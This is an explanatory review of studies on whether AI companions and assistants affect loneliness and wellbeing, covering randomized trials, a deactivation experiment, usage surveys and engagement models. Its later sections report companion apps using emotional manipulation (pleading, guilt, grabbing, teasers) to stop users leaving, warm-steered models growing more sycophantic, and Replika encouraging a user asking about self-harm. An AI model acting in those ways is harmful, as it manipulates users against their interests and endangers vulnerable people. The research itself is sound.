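Replika users and word-game players didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their friendships, family and community. One difference appeared on days 7 and 14, when Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the players), but it was gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this difference as a greater desire to connect with other people, but someone who says they need support right now may just be having a hard day.

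Participants' opinions of Replika were a poor guide to their questionnaire results. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their social life, with a correlation that rose from 0.61 on day 7 to 0.71 on day 21. But seeing it as humanlike had no significant link with their scores on the 18-item social health scale. A firm that asked these users whether its chatbot had improved their relationships would have received encouraging answers from those who found it most humanlike, but their scores would not have supported those answers.

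Replika wasn't especially habit-forming either. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of respondents from the word-game group said they had kept playing, while 22% of those from the Replika group said they had kept chatting. This counts against the idea that companions hook people who wouldn't otherwise have used them, but it doesn't show how easily people who sought out a companion can give it up.

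### A chatbot against another student

A University of British Columbia (UBC) trial compared texting a chatbot with texting a real person. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends and haven't yet made new ones. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

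Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, but by only about 2% among those who texted Sam, 404 Media reported. It also fell by about 2% among the diary writers, and without that group the researchers might have taken Sam's 2% for a small benefit. Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. UBC stresses that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

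It is hard to blame the result on a badly made chatbot. The researchers designed Sam to behave like an ideal friend, and its messages scored higher for empathy than the students' did, although a GPT model did the scoring and may give higher scores to writing by similar models. De Freitas writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, which would matter for a friendship. Li told Hepburn in the podcast episode *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that Sam did.

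De Freitas's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting. Petrova (2026) also notes this in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. The meeting may have helped the students trust each other, and the chatbot group had nothing equivalent.

Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Students did write less empathetically to Sam than to each other, but the trial didn't vary how much support they could give, so this remains a guess. The texting may also have worked partly because it gave students a good chance of making a friend on campus. A fellow student can invite you to a study group or a party, and about a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. This would also explain why De Freitas and colleagues' companion could match a stranger while Sam couldn't, since their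 strangers had 15 minutes together and little prospect of becoming friends.

The researchers left the chat rooms open for another week after the two weeks ended. Li told Hepburn that 33% of the human pairs carried on, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of the diary writers. Sam's return rate was nearly five times the diary's, but Sam had done no more to reduce loneliness. In the Princeton trial, the chatbot had the lower return rate, and loneliness again didn't differ between the groups.

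### Why short and long trials differ

Much of the difference comes from when researchers ask about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt right then, minutes after a friendly conversation. In the student trial, participants completed a standard loneliness scale, with questions about things like lacking companionship, before the two weeks and again on day 15. Talking to a chatbot for a few minutes can lift someone's mood without changing how many friends they have. Li compared Sam to a painkiller, which relieves the symptom for a while.

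Suppose a chat lowers loneliness by six points out of 100 and the effect lasts two hours. Averaged over a 16-hour day, that is less than one point, and it wouldn't show up on a questionnaire the next morning. The relief would still have been real, and someone who is miserable at 3 a.m. may care more about the next two hours than about their average for the month. It therefore matters how long the relief lasts, but these trials didn't measure that.

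Novelty may also make short trials look better. In the week-long experiment, the sharpest drop came on the first day. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. People liked it less and told it less over time. Mitsuku was much cruder than current chatbots, so interest in a modern one may last longer. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study in which Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to ChatGPT or a similar chatbot about their feelings every day. These people grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

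Trial length can't fully explain the different results, because at least one long trial found a benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, which De Freitas co-wrote, describes a six-week trial of a companion designed to support students' wellbeing. Students with the app became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without it. But the comparison group had no substitute activity, so some of the benefit could have come from having a daily routine or expecting the app to help. The word games and the diary in the other trials were meant to control for these effects. An app designed to improve wellbeing may also work better than Replika or Sam.

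How lonely people are at the start may also matter. According to Petrova, most of the UBC students weren't very lonely when the trial began, so they had little room to improve. PsyPost reports that researchers randomly assigned some of 120 severely lonely students to use Replika regularly and found that it could alleviate loneliness. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC trial's senior author, also thinks chatbot companions might be valuable for isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

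### What a null result leaves open

A null result means that researchers didn't detect a difference, and how much that rules out depends on how many people took part. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √(2 / n) standard deviations

Researchers can do better by taking account of each person's starting score. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for loneliness over a few weeks, the detectable difference shrinks to 0.6 times that size. Applied to these trials, the formula gives approximate figures:

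| Trial | Comparison | People per group | Detectable difference, final scores only (SD) | Detectable difference, using starting scores (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and OpenAI | Engaging voice and text | 327 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| UBC | Chatbot and diary | 99 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Princeton | Chatbot and word games | 78 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

None of these three trials was large enough to reliably detect a benefit or harm as small as the 0.10 SD effect in Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment. That would take about 1,570 people per group if the analysis used only final scores, or about 560 if it also used starting scores. The trials are good evidence that a few minutes a day with a chatbot doesn't greatly improve or damage typical volunteers' social lives within a month. They are consistent with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

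An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a fifth of users became less lonely by half an SD and another fifth became lonelier by the same amount, the trial would show no average change. Guingrich and Graziano looked for such a split by comparing 31 more psychologically vulnerable Replika users with 47 less vulnerable ones. The two groups reported similar effects on their social lives. But with so few people, the researchers would probably have missed any difference smaller than about two-thirds of an SD.

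The biggest limitation of these trials is how little chatbot use they involved. Researchers asked participants, most of whom hadn't gone looking for a companion, to chat for five or ten minutes a day or exchange a handful of messages. The results can't show what happens to someone who chooses a companion and talks to it for three hours every night. Researchers would also struggle to justify assigning a very lonely person to do that for a year, so evidence about the heaviest users will have to come mainly from following people who already use chatbots this way, or from paying some of them to stop.

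## Does everyday use of an AI assistant affect wellbeing?

Most of the ChatGPT users who became slightly less lonely during a two-week break from AI had used it mainly for work and other tasks, so the effect probably doesn't depend on treating a chatbot as a friend. Among Claude users, those who spent more minutes with it had about the same wellbeing as those who spent fewer. Both results can be right, because a quick question to an assistant can replace a long conversation with a person.

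### How much assistant use is emotional

OpenAI has studied how often people have emotional conversations with ChatGPT. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier is a prompt that asks a language model one question, such as whether ChatGPT called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, dependence, problematic use and self-esteem issues. The other 20 check for details, such as a user expressing affection, and run only if a related broad classifier returns yes. This saves computing time, but the detailed classifiers never run on conversations that the broad ones miss.

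The "nearly 40 million interactions" in OpenAI's summary of the work seem to be labels rather than conversations. The paper reports about 36 million labels, roughly 12 per conversation. The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of examples and treat the results as a description of broad patterns.

The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Voice users aren't typical of ChatGPT users. In a separate sample of about 399,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations.

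Power users had more emotional conversations than the random sample, but most still had very few. Among about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier for emotional content in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. An average would hide this group. If 5% of users had emotional content in 60% of their chats and everyone else had it in 1%, the average would be about 4%, which doesn't match the rate in either group.

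Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users through a pop-up. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of each group did. The researchers could match survey answers to conversation labels for about 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real.

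The survey mainly asked whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, so it can't show whether the emotional users were doing well or badly. It also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed anyone who never used the site, including people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, where voice mode was first available. The researchers followed power users for up to three months. For most, emotional content stayed level or became less common, but for a small group it increased. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something in these people's lives caused the increase.

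### What changed when people stopped

If emotional conversations are this rare, any widespread effect of assistants on wellbeing would have to come largely from ordinary tasks. The deactivation experiment is the best test of this so far. Of the 625 ChatGPT users in it, 84% said that productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment between May and July 2026 and compared how the two-week and one-day groups changed:

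| Outcome | Effect of the longer break (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | Narrowly missed |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

According to the paper's abstract, the break increased the time people spent socialising, but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. The average difference over the two weeks could have been due to chance. The gap did widen by a statistically significant amount, about 0.02 SD a day, which would fit with people taking time to change their routines.

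People in the two-week group worked about as long as the others, so they don't seem to have made time for friends by cutting their hours. They may still have got less done, since the researchers measured working time and not output.

When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the two-week group said they had improved, 42% reported little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed results. About 19% said they had sought out more interaction. Only 8% mentioned asking people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices. That last explanation isn't specific to AI, and some people who give up social media also socialise more offline.

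People who were socialising more and enjoying it more after one week also tended to be less lonely by the end. In an analysis they call exploratory, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the extra time socialising accounts for about 0.03 SD of the fall in loneliness and the extra satisfaction for about 0.05 SD. They assigned the break at random, but people's social lives could also have changed for other reasons. Someone whose week was already going well, for example, could have both seen more friends and felt less lonely.

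### How far to trust the fall in loneliness

The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. The larger bonus could have made people feel better about the whole experience and answer more cheerfully, but then their mood scores should have risen too, and they didn't.

The bonus also gave people a reason to hide any AI use. The browser extension that blocked AI services could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, because it checked the account's list of recent conversations. For other assistants used on a phone, the researchers relied on what participants told them. Among people in the two-week group who finished, 81% appeared to have complied fully. Any cheating probably made the measured effect smaller than the true one, because it made the two groups more alike.

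Payment also affected who took part. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people and accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who wanted more money, probably including many of the people who rely on AI most. A break could be a relief or a serious problem for those people, and the experiment can't show which.

Self-report is a harder problem, because participants who had just spent two weeks without AI could have guessed that the researchers were interested in their social life. The flat mood and wellbeing scores are evidence against a general wish to please, but participants' answers could still reflect a specific belief that giving up AI makes people more sociable. The researchers had also designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. They had planned to analyze only the first and last survey rounds but used all of them,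 though a version of the planned analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar estimates. Another team needs to repeat the trial before the finding can be treated as settled.

By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. By the follow-up survey two weeks later, the figures were 34% and 24%. If the one-day group had kept people at the same rate as the two-week group, 34 more of its members would have answered the follow-up. For their absence to explain the whole follow-up gap of 0.16 SD, those 34 would have had to be about 1.2 SD less lonely on average than the 209 who did answer. That is a big difference, so the uneven losses alone probably don't explain the result. But this calculation can't rule out that different kinds of people left each group.

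The follow-up gap is larger than the 0.10 SD during the break, but its p-value implies a range of roughly 0.03 to 0.30 SD, so there is no good evidence that the effect grew. It is also unclear why the effect lasted. The two-week group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group, but ChatGPT records from 326 participants showed no significant difference. If people had gone back to their old ChatGPT habits, the benefit may have lasted because they had revived some friendships or got used to asking people for help. Or they may have come to see themselves as people who had cut back, and answered accordingly.

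### Minutes and wellbeing among Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that people's wellbeing was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The company, which has a stake in the result, surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and matched the answers to its own usage records. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that minutes of use, active days, number of conversations and time since joining had almost no relationship with any of the four scores.

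For users as a whole, this is a fairly strong null result. A survey of 2,192 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.06, so a substantial link between minutes of use and wellbeing should have shown up. The evidence on the heaviest users is much weaker. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the report, says that the top 5% and 1% of users didn't have significantly lower wellbeing, but that these groups were small. With only 22 people in the top 1%, Anthropic would probably have missed any difference below about 0.6 SD.

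People who spent more time with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life and felt slightly more capable. Income might explain this, because well-paid people may use the tool more and also be happier with their lives. Changes in Claude use between March and September mostly had no clear link with changes in wellbeing. This comparison is more informative than the March survey because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, but it covers only the 28% who responded again in September.

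Anthropic's intentionality score measures whether people use AI by choice and feel in control of it. In March, 86% of respondents said that using AI was a considered choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, but 38% sometimes used it out of habit when they didn't need to. The score correlated with self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the scores have in common, about 13% for self-knowledge and 3% for life satisfaction.

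Some of that overlap may come from the questions. The self-knowledge questions cover whether people rely on their own judgement in decisions, which is close to whether they use AI by choice. People who tend to rate themselves highly would also score well on both. 虎嗅网 reports that when Anthropic adjusted for this tendency, the links with self-knowledge and relationships held up fairly well, while those with capability and life satisfaction weakened.

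Wellbeing could plausibly also affect how deliberately people use AI. Anthropic suggests that people who feel disconnected from others may open an AI app without thinking when they could have asked a friend. Age is another complication, since average intentionality rose from 3.54 out of 5 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 4.50 among people aged 65 and over. So it would be premature to tell people that they'd be happier if they used AI more deliberately.

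Anthropic wrote its own questions, which makes it hard to compare the scores with those from other studies. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that the company could easily have used validated questions (Faisal). The life satisfaction figures were close to the general public's in the World Values Survey, but that doesn't show that Claude has no effect, because its users may have been more or less satisfied than average before they started using it.

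### Feeling less capable

Capability was the only one of the four scores to change significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. If the score averages the four statements that 虎嗅网 lists, this is equivalent to about one person in three lowering one answer by one step. The biggest drop was on whether people felt they were building new skills and knowledge. Anthropic thinks people may feel that they are improving more slowly, not that they have got worse.

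The fall was 0.27 among 18- to 24-year-olds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) reports this as the fall on the new-skills statement, while 虎嗅网 and Faisal report it as the fall in overall capability. All three describe it as three times the fall for the whole sample, which fits the overall score (3 × 0.09 = 0.27) but not the new-skills statement, where the average fall was 0.12. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which could make anyone feel less capable. Without a comparison group of people who don't use Claude, Anthropic can't separate the effect of such a change from an effect of AI.

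In interviews with 535 users about their skills, 80% said they had improved a skill or gained a new one, and 15% said a skill had got worse. A quarter of those aged 18 to 24 reported a skill getting worse, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. Of the gains people described, 69% of the new skills and 39% of the improvements to existing ones depended on having AI available. People who reported losing a skill didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than other users rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, a capability score could stay high while someone's unaided skills declined, and only a test without AI would reveal the decline.

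In the deactivation experiment, the two-week and one-day groups did not differ significantly in how competent they felt when the break ended, but two weeks later the two-week group felt more competent by 0.18 SD. This might suggest that relying on AI makes people feel less able. But 凤凰网 reports that Claude users whose use increased over the six months felt slightly more capable. Both could happen if AI lets people take on harder work, while time without it reassures them that they can manage alone. Neither study tested people's actual abilities.

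### Why minutes can miss an effect

Anthropic compared people who use an assistant a lot with people who use it less, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared people who had an assistant with people who had temporarily lost it. An effect can appear in the second comparison but not the first. Suppose having an assistant makes everyone 0.10 SD lonelier, whether they use it for twenty minutes a day or three hours. Minutes of use would then not correlate with loneliness among users, but taking the assistant away would still make them less lonely.

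This could happen because minutes with an assistant are a poor measure of the contact it replaces, as in these invented cases:

| Use of the assistant | Minutes with the assistant | What the person would have done otherwise | Minutes of contact lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a recipe | 2 | Phoned a parent | 20 |
| Checking how to word an email | 5 | Asked a colleague | 10 |
| Fixing a spreadsheet | 120 | Worked through it alone | 0 |

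The person with the spreadsheet uses the assistant for by far the most minutes but has no less contact with other people. In Anthropic's interviews about relationships, 7% of 578 users said they had begun turning to AI instead of other people for help. A similar share, 8%, in the deactivation experiment mentioned turning to people instead of AI. However, the questions were different, and people may not notice all the conversations they no longer have.

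If loneliness instead rose steadily with each extra minute, Anthropic should have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. For example, if removing an average user's minutes lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD, and the standard deviation of minutes were about equal to their mean, minutes and loneliness would have a correlation of about 0.10, which a survey of this size would usually detect. The flat result is therefore some evidence against a steady effect per minute, but it isn't conclusive. The true effect of the break could be as small as 0.01 SD, and Anthropic asked about relationships more broadly. Its records also cover only Claude, so someone who looks like a light user may spend hours a day with ChatGPT.

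In the deactivation experiment, people who said they spent more time with AI each day didn't appear to benefit more from the break. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, but its margin of error was probably about 0.09 SD either way, nearly as large as the main effect. People also misjudge how much time they spend, which tends to hide real differences. So heavy users may have benefited somewhat more, or somewhat less, than average.

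How long people had used ChatGPT did predict who benefited. If Zhao and colleagues measured length of use in SDs, their figures imply that loneliness fell by about 0.21 SD among people who had used ChatGPT for one SD longer than average, and hardly changed among those one SD below average. They suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. But people chose when to start using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, such as their jobs or how many people they live with.

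The two studies are hardest to reconcile here, because Anthropic found no link between how long people had used Claude and how they rated their relationships. If years of use made people lonelier, we might expect long-standing Claude users to report worse relationships. But that difference might not appear if early users were better connected to begin with, or if new Claude users had already spent, say, three years using ChatGPT. An experiment could test this better by recruiting enough new and long-standing users to compare the effect of a break in each group.

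The studies agree fairly well about overall wellbeing. The two-week break had no measurable effect on it, and Claude users' life satisfaction had almost no link with how much they used Claude. Time spent may be more useful for spotting dependence, since the heaviest users in the MIT and OpenAI trial reported more of it, but participants chose their own hours, so heavy use may not have been the cause. A firm could cut its users' average session from thirty minutes to twenty without changing how much contact they have with other people, if they still asked the assistant for every recipe instead of asking someone they know.

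## Why might people keep using a chatbot that does not improve their wellbeing?

People may return to a chatbot because it comforts or entertains them for a while, because they have nobody else to talk to, or because it helps with things that wellbeing questionnaires don't cover. They may also keep wanting it after the enjoyment fades, or stay longer than they meant to because the product makes it hard to leave. A firm's return rate can be the same in all these cases. There is some evidence for each explanation, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes.

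### When wanting outlasts liking

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he barely enjoys. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could also separate wanting from liking. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults.

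The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that ranged from cold to warm. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through layers. Using about 16,000 examples of paired warm and cold replies, the researchers found a "steering vector", a list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to the model's own numbers at one layer, and cold replies more likely when subtracted. From the coldest version to the warmest, they subtracted the full vector, subtracted half, changed nothing, added half and added the full vector. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and showed an interest in the user, while the cold ones stayed formal.

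The researchers steered the models rather than instructing them to be warm or cold, because users can undo such instructions. In simulated chats, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale. Steered models, tested at a slightly stronger setting than in the trials, shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Steering also affected sycophancy, which rose from 37% at the cold end to 89% at the warm end over this wider range of settings, so some of the effects below may come from flattery.

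In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. This table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the main trial:

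| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging (0–100) | 11 points higher at first | Lead fell to 4 points by session 20 |
| How helpful (0–100) | No detectable difference | Steady |
| Sadness when the week's chats ended (0–100) | 6 points higher on average | Rose, and the gap widened |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | 10 points higher on average | Fell, and the gap narrowed |
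| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | 6 points higher at the end | Adjusted for answers at the start |
| Emotional health (SD) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | Adjusted for answers at the start |
| Social health (SD) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | Adjusted for answers at the start |

Engagement ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 of a point per session, or about three points over the month, but people didn't come to dislike them. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 per session, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap between the two. A firm that trained on first-day ratings would still overestimate how much users would prefer the warm versions a month later.

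The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking whether people felt sad that the week's conversations were over, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad that something is ending without feeling an urge to go back to it. The participants were also paid to return, so the trial can't show whether warmth would raise a real product's return rate.

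The wish for future companionship is better evidence. Using a warm version of the chatbot for four weeks raised this wish, but a single session had no detectable effect a month later. Talking about personal matters for four weeks also raised it, by 7.5 points compared with talking about policy. When the researchers offered people a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot in their own time, 44% did, but on average, users of warm versions were no more likely to than users of cold ones.

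Using warm chatbots rather than cold ones for four weeks brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health. This result is much more precise than those of the earlier trials, and it makes an advantage above about 0.10 SD unlikely. But it doesn't show how people would have done with no chatbot. The single-session trial gives a rough idea, because people who discussed personal matters for four weeks ended up with about the same emotional health as people who had chatted once, though the researchers didn't randomise who joined which trial.

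Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less, and 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency forming. That label seems too strong, because the sorting counted any rise or fall, however small. The odds they report also imply that about 21% of people with a cold version fitted this profile, compared with 25% of people with a warm one, so most people who fitted it would probably have done so with either version.

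The summary of a talk by an AISI researcher (Gausen, 2025, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*) goes further and calls the patterns "addiction-like". But Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement may describe their results better than addiction. Sadness at the end of a trial is also very different from problematic use.

### Comfort, fun and practical help

People in the short companion trials felt brief relief, which could be enough to bring them back every day. In the UK trial, people felt about 2.5 points out of 100 more positive after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, although this advantage shrank over the month. Someone who feels low most evenings has good reason to return for that brief improvement, unless the chatbot has replaced something with a longer effect, such as phoning a friend.

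What users say about these apps fits this explanation. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) criticises companion apps but notes that thousands of positive reviews praise them as non-judgemental, emotionally steady and always available. Scientific American describes an analysis of posts by Replika users, several of whom considered the app better than their real friends because it listened. Replika also told one user who asked about self-harm that they should go ahead. Most users could be right that an app comforts them even if it is dangerous for a few.

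Some people keep using chatbots because they enjoy them. In Pew's survey, far more American adults used them for fun than for companionship. In the UK trials, 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, although the pay may have influenced some of their answers. Most people don't expect a crime novel to make them more satisfied with their lives, and they don't regret reading it when it doesn't. But using a chatbot for fun can still take time away from sleep or friends, so what the chatbot replaced matters more than whether life satisfaction rose.

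Other users have few alternatives. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes typical Replika users as people who want to be more social but have few offline friends, live in small towns or are going through hard times. Without the app, someone like that might spend the evening alone. Their poor wellbeing score may reflect the circumstances that led them to the app, which is the selection problem again. But a lack of company doesn't explain everyone's use. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, about a third had chosen an AI companion over a real person for a serious conversation. These teenagers had someone to talk to but may not have trusted that person.

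Questionnaires also don't cover much of what people use assistants for. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance accounted for 29% of use, and finding information and writing for 24% each. Loneliness scales don't measure whether someone finished a report on time or understood a letter from the hospital. The appeal of a useful chatbot may last longer than the appeal of a warm one, since ratings of helpfulness in the UK trial held steady while the warm versions' lead in engagement shrank.

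Companions may have practical benefits too. In the same survey of teenagers, 18% used them to practise social interaction. But this practice may not improve their social skills, and people may think an assistant has saved them more time than it has. Researchers would need to test these benefits as carefully as they test effects on loneliness.

### A worthwhile visit that goes on too long

Even when people are right to return to a chatbot, they may stay longer than is good for them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest ate the crisps but may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

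Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, taking into account the chance of getting stuck. They wrote about feeds of posts and videos, but the same reasoning applies to messages in a chat.

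A visit has two phases. In the first, the user gets something out of each message. In the second, they have had enough but impulse keeps them there. The expected value of the visit to the reflective self is:

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Here v is the value of a message in the first phase, and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. q is the chance that, after each message, the user still has something to gain by staying. Once they have nothing more to gain, p is the chance that they continue to another message on impulse.

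If v = 1.4 and W = 0.4, each message in the first phase is worth 1 more than the alternative, and each later message is worth 0.4 less. If q is 0.9, the first phase lasts ten messages on average, and if p is about 0.95, the second lasts twenty. The visit is then worth 10 × 1 − 20 × 0.4 = +2, so the user is right to come back the next day, although stopping after ten messages would have given them +10.

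If a firm changes only how strongly the chatbot appeals to impulse, the results look like this:

| Messages after the user has had enough | Total messages | Value of the visit | Does the user return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +10 | Yes |
| 10 | 20 | +6 | Yes |
| 20 | 30 | +2 | Yes |
| 25 | 35 | 0 | Could go either way |
| 30 | 40 if they visited | −2 | No |

The firm would see sessions keep getting longer, with no fall in the return rate, until the user suddenly quit. By the third row, the user has lost four-fifths of the value of a visit. A return visit shows that using the chatbot was better than staying away, but not that the design is good for the user.

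Long sessions aren't always bad in this model. A better chatbot might give the user thirty messages worth +1 each, for a total of +30, but the firm would record the same thirty messages as in the visit worth +2. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that even a firm that cared only about its users' welfare could mistake a long visit for a valuable one, because it sees how long people stay but not how much they benefit.

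The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. It also assumes that people accurately predict what a visit will be worth. Someone who wrongly expects to stop after ten messages every time might keep returning even when each visit leaves them worse off. Still, most of the Claude users in Anthropic's survey felt in control of how much they used AI, even though many sometimes used it out of habit. Staying too long may therefore be common but not a serious problem for most users.

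### Companions that make it hard to leave

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye in ways that could lengthen the second phase. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o pose as a user 200 times on each of six apps. Each time, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. Harvard Business School partly funded the work.

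Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used one. This shows that a companion app can respond without these tactics, but it doesn't show that the other firms planned them. Their models could have learned them from romantic fiction or from users' role-play, and on some of these apps users write many of the characters.

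The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. In another experiment, 1,137 different people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages per person | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
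| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint worked best, keeping people for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral farewell. In a repeat with 1,160 people, the hint made them more curious but no more likely to think they would enjoy continuing. It worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a close relationship.

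Many of the extra messages came from people who were trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone replied to one of the tactics, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot. A firm that counts messages would record all of these replies as engagement.

Pleading and pretending to grab the user could drive customers away. People also found the hint more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it didn't make them any more likely to say they would quit. Competition may therefore do little to discourage the hint, which was the most effective tactic. However, what people say they would do with an imaginary app is only a rough guide to what they would do with a real one. The experiments also measured only the minutes after a goodbye, so they help explain why people stay longer but not why they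 return the next day.

Guilt might matter more for people who have used a companion for months. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that when a chatbot acts distressed, users want to look after it, so leaving means giving up comfort and abandoning something that seems to need them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that users' protectiveness and the lack of a natural end to the relationship could both do harm, but describes its account of causes and effects as speculative. In the goodbye experiment, guilt didn't explain why people stayed, which is some evidence against the idea, but those people had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

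### Grief when a companion changes

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children using the app. Chatbots that had flirted with paying users began asking to change the subject. Some users said they were heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. About a month later, the company let existing users restore the old version.

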